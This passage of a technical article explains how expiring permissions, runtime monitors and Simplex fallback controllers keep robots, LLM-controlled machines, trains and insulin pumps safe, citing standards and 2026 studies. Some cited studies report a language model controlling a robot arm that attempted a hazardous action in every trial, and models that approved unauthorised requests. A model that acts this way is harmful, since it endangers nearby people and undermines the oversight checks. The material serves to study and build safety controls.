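In an April 2026 study, Qin and colleagues tested checks before and during motion on a wider range of tasks. They simulated a robot arm on a mobile base that could navigate, handle objects and combine the two. Each of the 1,000 trials used one of six skills in one of four settings, which ranged from a relaxed simulation to a workspace shared with people. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request. In the other half, a problem arose after the start, such as the arm using too much force or a person coming close.

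The simulation experiments compared the framework with five alternatives, including the researchers' own versions of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which screen a robot's plans before it acts.

| Design | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during motion | Unsafe actions that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
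| Fixed rules before the start | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style screening | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style screening | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The three best designs blocked the same share of requests because they used the same checks before the start. The designs that scored zero for detection during motion had no monitor. As with the excavator, the comparison confirms that a check before the start cannot catch a later problem, which was clear enough without an experiment. The monitor's score depends on the chance of detection preset in the simulation.

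The framework let 17 unauthorised actions through and refused no legitimate ones. The 17 are consistent with the proof that every request goes through both checks, because a check can give the wrong result. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of false refusals to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect some false refusals in real use.

The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. By design, it reacted to people only in the shared workspace, which made up a quarter of the trials. Its preset chance of detecting a violation there was 90%, so the expected overall rate was about 22%. One of the settings without detection was for a real robot that works away from people. A visitor who walked into such an area would be in danger because nobody had planned for visitors.

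In a separate test of human approval, the simulated robot requested medium- and high-risk actions in the shared workspace, and the program decided at random whether a supervisor had approved them. With the approval gate in place, the framework blocked every unapproved request. One abstract of the study reports that 34.2% of unapproved high-risk requests would have proceeded without the gate, but the results of what appears to be a later version report 100%. The higher figure fits the later description of the test, in which no other component checked for approval. Either way, the test shows that the gate blocks requests without approval, but not whether a busy supervisor would approve the right ones.

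The checks before the start averaged 0.47 microseconds, about a thousandth of the excavator gateway's time. Qin and colleagues estimate that message passing in a real robot's middleware would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which would bring the total much closer to the gateway's time.

### From simulation to physical robots

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a permission check in a setup closer to real equipment. The check ran on the small computer that controls a smart-home test site, with live messages from other programs. To unlock the front door, a program needed a valid lease and a sensor reading less than 30 seconds old that showed the resident was home. A version that checked only the lease admitted the 24 of 60 unauthorised requests that had a valid lease but an outdated or missing reading. Across five policies, the full check admitted all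 150 authorised requests and none of the 682 violations, taking about a millisecond for each.

Language models were much worse at checking requests. When Zhan and colleagues gave models the complete policy in words and asked them to approve or refuse each request, the models approved 18% of the unauthorised ones. Three of the six model set-ups accepted every reading that was only a second or two too old. A few lines of ordinary code can compare two times correctly, which is a good reason to use such code to check expiry. The requests went to a software inbox and did not operate any physical locks.

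Some 2026 studies used physical robots, but they tested other kinds of check. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), the model GPT-6 Astra controlled a low-cost robot arm. In 15 trials of three household tasks with an obvious hazard, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, the model attempted the harmful action every time and completed it in four. Asking the model before the first motion whether it would carry out the instruction would have stopped all 15 trials and flagged none of 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, a check that missed 18% of hazardous instructions would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 15. The check also happens before the arm moves, so it cannot detect whether someone withdraws permission later.

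Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, add conditions that a monitor checks while the robot works. They tested the design on 230 written commands and 30 simulated scenes, and then on a physical robot, for which they reported qualitative results. *ROSClaw* (2026) checks each command against speed limits and a list of permitted functions, and has a separate emergency stop. Its developers demonstrated it on a four-legged robot near a volunteer.

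There appears to be no published test from 2026 in which researchers withdrew a lease from a physical robot in mid-motion, although one could easily have been missed. In Tan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, real movements did end when the lease expired. But the pendulum had no load to spill, and its cart ran on a short rail, whereas a loaded excavator's bucket may travel several metres before it stops.

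## What the machine does when permission ends

When the operator closed the dump site, the excavator's monitor could detect the lost permission within 10 milliseconds, but the loaded machine needed seconds to come to rest. Likewise, when a lease expires, the machine still has the speed, height, posture and load it had at that moment. The fallback has to deal with all of these, so expiry is only as safe as the fallback. A drone whose fallback is to switch off its motors will crash if its lease expires in flight, even if it expires on schedule.

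### Five fallbacks and three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power. A *category 0* stop cuts the power at once. A *category 1* stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then cuts it. A *category 2* stop also brings the machine to rest under power but leaves the power on afterwards, so the motors can hold the machine in place.

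| Fallback | Stop category | A machine it suits | A machine it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | 0 | An arm with brakes that close when power fails | A drone in flight |
| Brake under power | 1 or 2 | A fast-moving arm with a part in its gripper | A walking robot in mid-step |
| Hold position | 2 | A drone that can hover in clear air | An arm that has trapped someone's hand |
| Finish a short manoeuvre | Any, after the manoeuvre | A walking robot with one foot off the ground | An arm whose path a person has just entered |
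| Move to a refuge | Any, on arrival | A car in traffic that can reach the hard shoulder | A drone that has lost track of its position |

Cutting the power needs no working software, which makes it very dependable for a machine that can stand still. Many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that electric power holds open, so cutting the power closes them. A drone has nothing comparable to hold it in place, so if it lost power at a height of 10 metres, it would hit the ground after about 1.4 seconds at 14 metres per second.

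Braking under power is gentler, but it works only if the motors, sensors and controller are still working. It suits an arm that might drop the part it is holding if it stopped abruptly. A walking robot that stops all its joints in mid-step is likely to fall, because its body keeps moving forward over the foot on the ground. It should put the other foot down before it stops.

A machine that finishes a manoeuvre or travels to a refuge keeps moving after its lease has ended, so the governance layer has to approve this movement when it grants the lease and keep the necessary space free. The machine also needs enough energy to complete the movement. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and is 600 metres from its landing place needs a minute of battery power for the return flight alone. If its lease lets it continue the task until only 30 seconds of power remain, it may be unable to get back.

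The best fallback can also change during a task, as it did for the excavator between swinging and dumping.

### The Simplex architecture and the recoverable set

Even a suitable fallback can start too late. In the earlier calculation, a standing robot leaning 1° could right itself with its toes only if it started within about 0.68 seconds.

The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, addresses this problem for controllers that nobody can fully verify. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the machine, while a simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers have analysed, stands by. A switch checks the machine in every cycle and hands control to the simpler controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical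 systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

The switch needs to know the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without breaking a safety limit on the way. A state here means everything that determines how the machine will move next, such as its position, heading and speed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, define the set, in slightly simplified notation, as

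$$\mathcal{A} = \{x_0 : x(t) \in \mathcal{X}_S \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \text{ and } x(t) \to \mathcal{E}\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the state in which the simple controller takes over and $x(t)$ is the state $t$ seconds later. $\mathcal{X}_S$ contains the states that respect the safety limit, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a target region in which the machine is stable. The condition must hold for every value of the uncertain quantities in the model, such as the curvature of the path.

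Engineers can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they look for a smaller set inside it. The switch may act too late if their estimate extends beyond the true set, and it will repeatedly interrupt the controller unnecessarily if the estimate is much too small.

A lease needs the same analysis, with one difference. A Simplex switch responds to the machine's state, whereas a lease expires by the clock, whatever the machine is doing. It can therefore expire in any state that its scope allows. If the fallback would fail from even one of those states, an expiry at that moment leads to an accident, although every timer has worked. The machine may also keep moving for a short time before the fallback takes effect. This gives the rule

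$$F_d(\mathcal{S}) \subseteq \mathcal{A}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states that the scope allows and $F_d(\mathcal{S})$ contains all the states that the machine can reach from them during a delay $d$. In words, every state the scope allows must be one from which the fallback succeeds, even after the delay.

As a possible exception, the machine could leave the recoverable set briefly if it were certain to return before its permission expired, since it has the expiry time in advance. A walking robot might jump over a gap in this way. But its permission could be revoked in mid-jump, so the exception is safe only if the robot can still finish the jump after a revocation.

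### How fast a lease may let a machine drive

For a machine that brakes in a straight line, the recoverable set follows from school physics. During the delay $d$, the machine travels $v \times d$ at its speed $v$. It then brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ and travels another $v^2/(2a)$. The total must fit into the clear distance $D$:

$$v\,d + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le -a\,d + \sqrt{(a\,d)^2 + 2aD}$$

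With 2 metres clear, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the speed limit is about 2.6 metres per second. A lease that specified only the task and the aisle might allow 3 metres per second. A machine stopping from that speed would still be moving at about 1.5 metres per second after 2 metres.

A reaction delay of one second lowers the limit to about 1.46 metres per second. If the delay stays at 0.1 seconds but a wet floor halves the deceleration, the limit is 1.9 metres per second. Engineers therefore have to calculate the limit from the worst braking they expect, not from braking measured on a dry floor with an empty machine.

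The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person walks towards the machine at 1.6 metres per second, the machine must be driving no faster than about 1.45 metres per second to stop before they meet. A scope for an aisle with people in it should allow for their walking speed.

### Tests of Simplex designs

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems, one of which balanced a rod on a rotating arm. A small neural network controlled the arm every 4 milliseconds, and a monitor checked it every 2 milliseconds. The monitor calculated a number from the angles and speeds, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. At 1, the simple controller took over. The network regained control only when the number fell below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the system switch back and forth rapidly. When a strong push disturbed the rod,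 the simple controller took over and restored the balance.

Calculating this number took less than half a microsecond, but a round trip to the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, almost the whole cycle. The monitor therefore also acted as a watchdog, checking that a fresh answer had arrived.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this design. The monitor checked the current state, but one bad command could carry the rod out of the true recoverable set before the next check. A guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the set was very cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

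Their other machine was a rover that drove through a corridor about 20 metres long. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner, measured distances ten times a second. As an obstacle came closer, the safe controller capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. These steps approximate the braking formula. The researchers chose the limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan period. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover would travel about 30 centimetres in that time.

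The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones smaller than the front zones to avoid many unnecessary stops. This was a reasonable compromise at the neural network's normal maximum of 1 metre per second, but the side zones would need reassessing before the rover drove faster.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They stopped training a neural network early so that it would drive the robot badly. To estimate the recoverable set, they ran 1,190,700 simulations of a simple steering method on random paths. From these, they predicted that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres from its path after the simple method took over.

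On a track with right-angled corners, the robot strayed up to 2.753 metres with the undertrained network alone and up to 0.936 metres under Simplex. The robot stayed within the limit under Simplex, but the prediction was wrong because the random paths had not included such sharp corners. If the limit had been 0.7 metres, the same error would have broken it. Simplex also reduced the robot's average speed on this track from 0.805 to 0.500 metres per second, partly because the simple method had to stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over.

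In their 2026 study, Jäger and colleagues replaced the random simulations with a calculation that covers whole ranges of states and path curvatures. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the simple controller. The robot then only had to look up whether its predicted state was in the stored set. The design has two fallback controllers. One drives more slowly and can recover from more states, while the other is faster and takes over when it can do so safely.

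The calculation worked as long as the robot behaved like its equations. In 4,000 idealised simulations, the researchers reversed the steering commands for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. The switch looked only one control cycle, or 50 milliseconds, ahead. That was far too short for a physical robot driving in circles. The table totals the results across all fallback set-ups and circle sizes.

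| How far ahead the switch looked | Times the fallback took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A switch that looks further ahead acts earlier, which leaves room for these effects. But the researchers found the necessary 0.75 seconds of lookahead by trial, so the mathematical guarantee no longer covers the complete robot. Jäger and colleagues want to include the missing effects in the calculation. Even a carefully calculated lease scope therefore needs a margin from physical trials.

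The switch was fast. Over 81,749 cycles, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The slowest decision used about 8% of the robot's 50-millisecond cycle. It also took almost 150 times as long as the average, and Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained the difference. In a balance loop that runs 1,000 times a second, the same delay would last more than four cycles.

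A further test paired the switch with a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, with the switch looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most a little over a second.

In these tests, a push, a steering fault, an obstacle or a badly trained network triggered the fallback, rather than the end of a permission. The results therefore show how well a prepared controller can recover, but not whether it would start correctly when a lease runs out.

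Wrong sensor data are a more serious gap. The rover's monitor and its safe controller both relied on the same LiDAR. If the scanner missed a glass door, the monitor would not trigger a stop, and the safe controller would have no better information. Similarly, a delivery robot with a wrong position estimate could calculate that it was in the middle of the pavement while it drove into the road. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as a safety layer for machines that use large AI models, but they warn that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the simplified picture of the world that later checks depend on. They recommend that a component report "unknown" when its information becomes unreliable. This report could trigger the switch to the fallback, but the fallback would then have to work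 without the missing information, which might be possible for braking in a straight line but not for driving to a refuge.

### What standards and law require

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (2025 edition), has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger automatically. If people's safety depended on a lease expiring, the expiry would be closer to a protective stop.

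The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets legal requirements for a much wider range of machines. If the power supply or network connection fails, fluctuates or returns, this "shall not lead to hazardous situations". The machine must not start unexpectedly, and it must still be able to stop if it has already received a stop command. Nothing the machine holds may fall, so simply cutting the power is not allowed for a gripper that needs power to keep its grip.

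This clause does not require a machine to stop when it loses its connection. A robot that can safely drive on to the end of its released route, as VDA 5050 allows, could comply. The manufacturer has to choose a fallback that is safe for the particular machine.

The legal rules on stopping closely match the stop categories. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned, as in category 0 or 1. If there is an operational reason to leave the power on, as in category 2, "the stop condition shall be monitored and maintained". An emergency stop must end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The law therefore does not treat the fastest stop as always the safest. It also describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute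 for them".

A person must normally take a deliberate action to restart a machine, whatever caused it to stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart without that action if doing so creates no hazard. A new lease alone should therefore not restart a robot whose previous lease expired, unless the robot can establish that its surroundings are still safe.

The Regulation also introduces rules for autonomous mobile machinery. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm machinery association CEMA, such a machine can have a supervisor who monitors it while it works autonomously. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. The supervisor's role is a legal form of the governance layer. Because a remote supervisor's stop command can get lost, the machine must also meet the rule on lost connections.

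The Regulation does not cover road vehicles or aircraft, so it would not determine what a self-driving car should do when its permission ends in traffic.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. The printed text originally gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date, as a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP to the EU's July 2026 changes to its AI rules, still gives 20 January.

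The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) requires the European Commission to extend the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements to high-risk AI systems that serve as safety components, with effect by 2 August 2028. These rules could cover a neural network that detects people and determines when a robot must stop.

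## Deployed systems: expiring permission in robots, factories, trains and insulin pumps

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated machines or ran for only minutes at a time. Some products in everyday use have relied for years on permission that lapses when messages stop. Their time limits range from a few hundredths of a second on a factory robot to half an hour on an insulin pump, and the machine does not always stop when the time runs out.

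### Spot's lease determines who may command the robot

Boston Dynamics was selling its Spot robot by May 2020, under terms that rule out use in homes or near children (*Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, 2020). Before a program, called a *client*, can move the robot, it must acquire a lease from a service on the robot. The service grants the lease to any authorised client that requests it while no other client holds it, without assessing the task. A lease can cover the whole body or only the legs, the arm or the gripper, so one client could make the robot walk while another moves its arm.

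The holder keeps the lease by checking in, which the standard software in Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.lease* (2023) does every two seconds by default. If the holder goes too long without checking in, the lease becomes stale and another client may acquire it. A client can also take a lease that is still live, but Boston Dynamics reserves this for a person who knows what they are taking control from.

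According to the lease definition from Boston Dynamics (2022), the robot continues to accept commands under a stale lease, and using the lease makes it fresh again. If a laptop loses contact for a minute and nobody else claims the robot, the laptop can carry on without new permission when the connection returns. This is convenient for an operator with a patchy radio link, but it is the opposite of the rule in *Physical AI*, where a late message cannot restore an expired lease.

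Each lease carries a list of numbers that shows how recent it is. To compare two leases, the robot reads both lists from the left until it finds a difference, and the higher number wins. A holder can delegate control by adding a number to the end of the list, which creates a *sub-lease*. In an example from Boston Dynamics, a client takes over from the tablet that a person uses to drive Spot, then delegates the walking to the robot's navigation program. With illustrative numbers, the sequence looks like this:

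| Event | Lease | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet sends a walking command | [5, 13] | Accepts it |
| The client takes over the robot | [6] | Makes the client the owner |
| The client gives the navigation program a destination | [6, 1] | Accepts it |
| The navigation program sends a walking command | [6, 1, 1] | Accepts it |
| The tablet sends another command | [5, 14] | Refuses it, because 5 is lower than 6 |
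| The client sends a command of its own | [6, 2] | Accepts it, because 2 is higher than 1 |

The first number settles the comparison, so it does not matter that the tablet has sent more commands (14) than the client. In the last row, the client takes control back from the navigation program by sending a newer command. The robot uses the same rule to reject late messages from a single client. The standard software raises the last number with each command, so if [6, 2] arrives after [6, 3], the robot refuses it even though the client still owns the robot.

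The first number serves the same purpose as the epoch number described earlier, but Boston Dynamics uses "epoch" for a separate label, which the lease service can generate at random when it starts. The robot compares numbers only between leases with the same label. A lease from before a restart therefore fails the check even if the counter has gone back to 1.

### What makes Spot stop

Boston Dynamics' descriptions differ on what happens when a client stops checking in. According to comments in the 2023 source code, missed check-ins will typically make the robot stop and power off, but under the 2022 definition a stale lease can keep working. Both can be true because a lost connection stops several kinds of message at once. A stale lease only makes the robot available to another client, while other timers stop its motion.

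The quickest of these is usually the end time on a command. Boston Dynamics' *basic command.proto* (2022) requires one on every command to walk at a given velocity or along a given path, "to prevent runaway commands", and the company's *Protocol Documentation* requires one for arm velocities. The robot also refuses a command that arrives after its end time or has an end time too far in the future, according to the errors listed in the company's *Robot Command*.

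Boston Dynamics advises developers to send Spot short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the client fails. If each command lasts one second and Spot walks at half a metre per second, it will travel at most half a metre after the last command arrives, plus its stopping distance.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a second timer, which belongs to the software emergency stop. One or more registered clients must check in within a set time. Each check-in must answer a challenge like the one in *Physical AI*. The client returns the robot's latest number with every binary digit flipped, so that 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong answer does not reset the timer.

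If the time runs out, Spot turns off its motors. A client can also request a stop that either cuts motor power at once or lets the robot sit first. Boston Dynamics recommends letting it sit first where possible, because a standing robot drops when its motors lose power.

Whether Spot stops within seconds of losing contact depends on its settings, so a customer has to check the configuration of each robot. The timeout for the emergency-stop client that the robot's firmware monitors can be set as high as 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours. Since software release 3.3, Spot can also operate without the emergency-stop service.

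In newer software such as Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, a client gives the robot a single policy with several deadlines for reacting to silence. In one example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts walking back the way it came after 15, turns off its motors after 25 and shuts down after 60. Acquiring a lease automatically adds a policy that marks the lease as stale after a period without check-ins. The client may remove this policy, and the robot can operate without any policy.

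According to Boston Dynamics' *Release Notes*, the service is no longer in its test phase, and Spot, the tablet and the company's fleet software, Orbit, now use it. Boston Dynamics' sample code checks in every three seconds and turns the motors off after 30 seconds without a check-in, so the motors stay on even if several messages are lost.

If Spot loses its connection somewhere people cannot go, the standard reaction of sitting down and powering off would strand it there. Walking back may restore the connection, but Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that a robot walking without supervision may make matters worse, and recommends a short limit on how far it may go. The emergency-stop timer keeps running during the return and can make Spot sit down partway. Under the policy above, Spot has only ten seconds before its motors turn off, enough to walk about 10 metres at 1 metre per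 second.

The right response to lost contact depends on where the robot is. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* for release 2.0, an early version, says that the robot sits after three seconds without contact and turns off its motors after eight. This is a sensible fallback on a level floor, but the guide warns that Spot may slide or fall if it tries to sit on stairs. The 2022 command definition includes a power-off command that may first walk the robot down the stairs.

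Boston Dynamics probably has the data to judge how well these reactions work. Its *Spot Privacy Notice* lists falls, collisions and details of lost connections among the data that robots send to the company. Owners of the Enterprise version can turn off this reporting, so the record would be incomplete. The company does not appear to have published how often a lost connection led to a fall. A low number of injuries would also be weak evidence that the timers work, because the user guide tells people to stay at least 2 metres away from the moving robot.

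### Silence detectors in ROS 2 and robot arms

Programs in the ROS 2 middleware usually exchange messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG). DDS has a "lease duration" setting that specifies how long a sender may stay silent before the system reports it as lost. The setting is part of a feature called *liveliness* and does not grant permission.

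Burek (2019), in *ROS QoS*, argued for adding this feature and two others to ROS 2. A *deadline* sets the longest acceptable gap between messages, and a *lifespan* sets the age at which a message is too old to deliver. A lifespan could block a stale driving command, but not a fresh one from a program with no right to drive.

In the automatic liveliness mode that eProsima's *Liveliness* describes, the middleware renews the lease for as long as the sending program runs and stays connected. In the manual modes, the program has to confirm regularly that it is alive. If a planner gets stuck in a loop, the automatic mode may go on reporting it as alive. *Physical AI* guards against this fault by forbidding a background heartbeat from renewing a lease. A manual confirmation helps only if the developer places it after the work that matters, since a separate timer could keep sending it while the planner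 is stuck.

The software company RTI describes two settings for a whole program: how often it announces itself and how long other programs wait before they consider it dead. If a program announces itself every 5 seconds and the others wait 12, one lost announcement does no harm, because the next arrives 10 seconds after the last one received. If two in a row are lost, the others consider the program dead, although it may be working normally. A longer wait would prevent this false alarm but delay detection of a real failure.

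A developer who keeps the default settings may get no warning when a sender is lost. The standard profile in ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* leaves the lease duration at its default, which middleware usually treats as infinite. Sender and receiver each have a lease duration, and an open entry in OMG's *DDS 1.5 RTF Avatar* notes that a rule in the DDS specification on detecting lost senders does not specify which one applies. If the sender's lease is one second and the receiver's is three, software from two suppliers could report a loss two seconds apart. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel 60 centimetres in that time.

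In ROS 2, the developer has to write the reaction to a lost sender, but some robot arms have one built in. On arms made by Mecademic, a velocity command lasts 0.05 seconds by default, and the user can set any limit from 0.001 to 1 second. If no new command arrives in that time, the arm brings its joints to rest. With the default limit, a tool moving at half a metre per second would travel 2.5 centimetres before the arm began to slow down.

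Any program in command of the arm can keep it moving by sending another velocity. The timer protects against a crashed program or a broken cable, but it cannot check whether a supervisor still wants the work done.

### The watchdog in factory safety networks

PROFIsafe is a protocol that lets safety devices communicate over an ordinary factory network. For example, a light curtain reports an interrupted beam to a safety controller, which then signals a drive to stop. The controller also sends the drive regular messages while everything is in order. Each message in effect lets the drive run a little longer, which is close to a very short lease covering one output.

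The receiving device runs a watchdog with a time limit called F_WD_Time. If no fresh, valid message arrives in time, the device switches to its safe values, which for a drive normally means stopping. The protocol shows that messages are fresh by changing a *toggle bit* as the exchange proceeds. A frozen controller therefore cannot keep the machine running, even if its cable stays connected.

Testers check this directly. A forum member replying to Booster (2024) in *PROFIsafe Watchdog tolerance* explained that test equipment sets up a normal exchange, stops changing the toggle bit, and measures how long the device takes to report the timeout. It repeats the test to find the shortest and longest times. These measurements are much better evidence for the timer than a service record without incidents, but they don't show how far a press or conveyor moves after its drive receives the stop.

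The watchdog also determines how far a light curtain must stand from a dangerous part. ABB's *Safety function response time* gives the formula

$$\text{SFRT} = \text{TWCDT} + \max_i \Delta T_{\text{WD},i}$$

SFRT, the safety function response time, is the longest time the system may take to react to a signal or a fault. TWCDT, the total worst-case delay, is the delay when every component from the sensor to the output takes its maximum time. The manual *PROFIsafe*, which takes the same formula from a 2010 description of the protocol, defines $\Delta T_{\text{WD},i}$ as the watchdog time of component $i$ minus its worst-case delay. The formula adds only the largest of these differences, so it allows for one component failing silently while the others respond within their limits.

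Suppose the components together take at most 120 milliseconds. This includes 50 milliseconds for a message link whose watchdog is set to 100. If this link has the largest difference, the response time is

$$120 + (100 - 50) = 170 \text{ ms}$$

If an engineer raises the watchdog time to 200 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, the response time rises to 270 milliseconds. A hand approaching at 2 metres per second travels another 20 centimetres in the extra 100 milliseconds, so the light curtain has to stand that much further away. The 270 milliseconds does not include the machine's stopping time. In a worked example, ABB's *AC500-S* (2017) likewise adds a difference equal to half of the larger communication watchdog time.

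A short watchdog time also has a drawback, because the watchdog can trigger when there is no error. The manual *Configuring the safety program* warns that the limit must be long enough to prevent this, and ABB wants it to be at least twice a cycle-time setting in the safety controller for the same reason. *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* (PS-cE, 2024) quotes a recommended upper limit from the PROFIsafe profile, which is that the watchdog time should exceed the combined delays of the device, the controller and the network by no more than 30%. For combined delays of 80 milliseconds, the limit would be 104 milliseconds, leaving only 24 for unexpected delays.

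Whether the result is fast enough depends on the machine. *Configuring the safety program* defines the *process safety time* as how long a process can be left to itself without becoming dangerous, and requires the longest response time to be shorter than this. Likewise, in PLCnext's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)*, the engineer starts with the longest response the application can tolerate and derives the watchdog times from it.

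Factories have used PROFIsafe since around 2000, so its short timers are compatible with production. The permission it gives is narrow. The controller can check that a gate is closed and a light curtain is clear, but a supervisor needs another process to decide whether the machine should do a particular job.

### Movement authority in the European Train Control System

On a railway, the governance layer decides how far a train may go. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common signalling system for Europe's railways. In ETCS Level 2, the signalling system first locks the route and confirms that it is clear. A computer called the *radio block centre* then sends the train a *movement authority*, which is permission to run to a stated point on the track. The computer on the train works out the highest safe speed at each point and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast.

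SUBSET-026, the specification from the European Union Agency for Railways, limits a train's authority to move mainly by place. If the train receives no further message, it may continue to the end of its authority and must stop there. In normal running, a new authority arrives well before the train gets there and moves the end point forward. Released routes in VDA 5050 work in much the same way. The method is safe if nothing else can use the reserved stretch in the meantime.

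The specification also allows an authority to include a time limit for a section of track that the railway may need back. If the train has not reached a given point when the time runs out, its computer moves the end of the authority back to the start of that section. The signalling system can then give the section to another train, but only after waiting long enough to ensure that the first train's timer has run out.

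Another timer deals with lost radio contact. The train compares the time stamp on the last valid message with its own clock. If the message is older than a limit called T_NVCONTACT, the train makes an emergency stop, applies the normal service brake, or does nothing. The railway authorities in each country choose the limit and the reaction. The message's age counts from its time stamp, not its arrival, so a slow radio link cannot extend the time allowed. The radio block centre stamps its messages in the train's own time, so the two do not need synchronised clocks.

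The limit can be up to 254 seconds or infinite. Unless a country sets its own values, it is infinite and the train does not react. Even then, the train has a reserved stretch of track ahead of it and has to stop at the end. Automatic braking at every gap in radio coverage would cause many spurious stops, some of them in tunnels or on bridges, where passengers are hard to reach.

The contact timer is useful when something changes on the reserved track. If rocks fall on the line, the radio block centre can send an emergency stop, but a train without contact will not receive it. With a limit of 20 seconds, a train at 300 kilometres per hour covers about 1.7 kilometres before it starts to brake. At a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs another 5 kilometres to stop. With no limit, it could run to the end of its authority. If the chosen reaction is the service brake, the train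 may release it when a valid message arrives before it has stopped, so a short interruption only delays the train.

The centre can also shorten an authority before it is used up. In the gentlest method, it proposes a new end point, and the train accepts only if it can still stop there. The centre must treat the old authority as in force until it receives that acceptance. In a conditional emergency stop, a train that has already passed the proposed stopping point reports this instead of braking. Both methods require an answer from the train, as revocation does in VDA 5050.

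Trains have carried passengers under Level 2 since the mid-2000s, including on the high-speed line between Rome and Naples, which opened with it in December 2005. This record is strong evidence that a railway can run for years on authorities that a computer renews by radio. It is much weaker evidence about the contact timer, because countries use different settings and a train that loses contact usually has a clear track ahead anyway.

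### Insulin rates that lapse

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, and many wear a pump that delivers it at a programmed *basal rate*. In an automated system, a glucose sensor sends a reading about every five minutes, and a small computer or phone adjusts the pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, but the pump can't safely stay off for long either, because too little insulin lets acids build up in the blood, which is also life-threatening.

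The open-source project OpenAPS, which Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand started, published a reference design in 2015. Its algorithm sets a *temporary basal rate*, typically for 30 minutes, and leaves the pump's programmed rate unchanged. As new readings arrive, it replaces or extends the temporary rate if needed. The pump keeps time itself, so if the computer crashes or moves out of range, the temporary rate still expires on schedule and the pump returns to its programmed rate without receiving a message.

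The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Take a pump with a programmed rate of 1 unit per hour and a temporary rate of 3, the most that OpenAPS allows by default when the programmed rate is the same all day. If the connection fails just after the command, the pump delivers at most

$$(3 - 1) \times 0.5 = 1 \text{ unit}$$

more than programmed. In a person whose glucose falls by 2.8 millimoles per litre for each unit, this could turn a normal level into a low one, but the error stops growing after half an hour. If the higher rate continued through an eight-hour night, the excess would be 16 units, which could be fatal.

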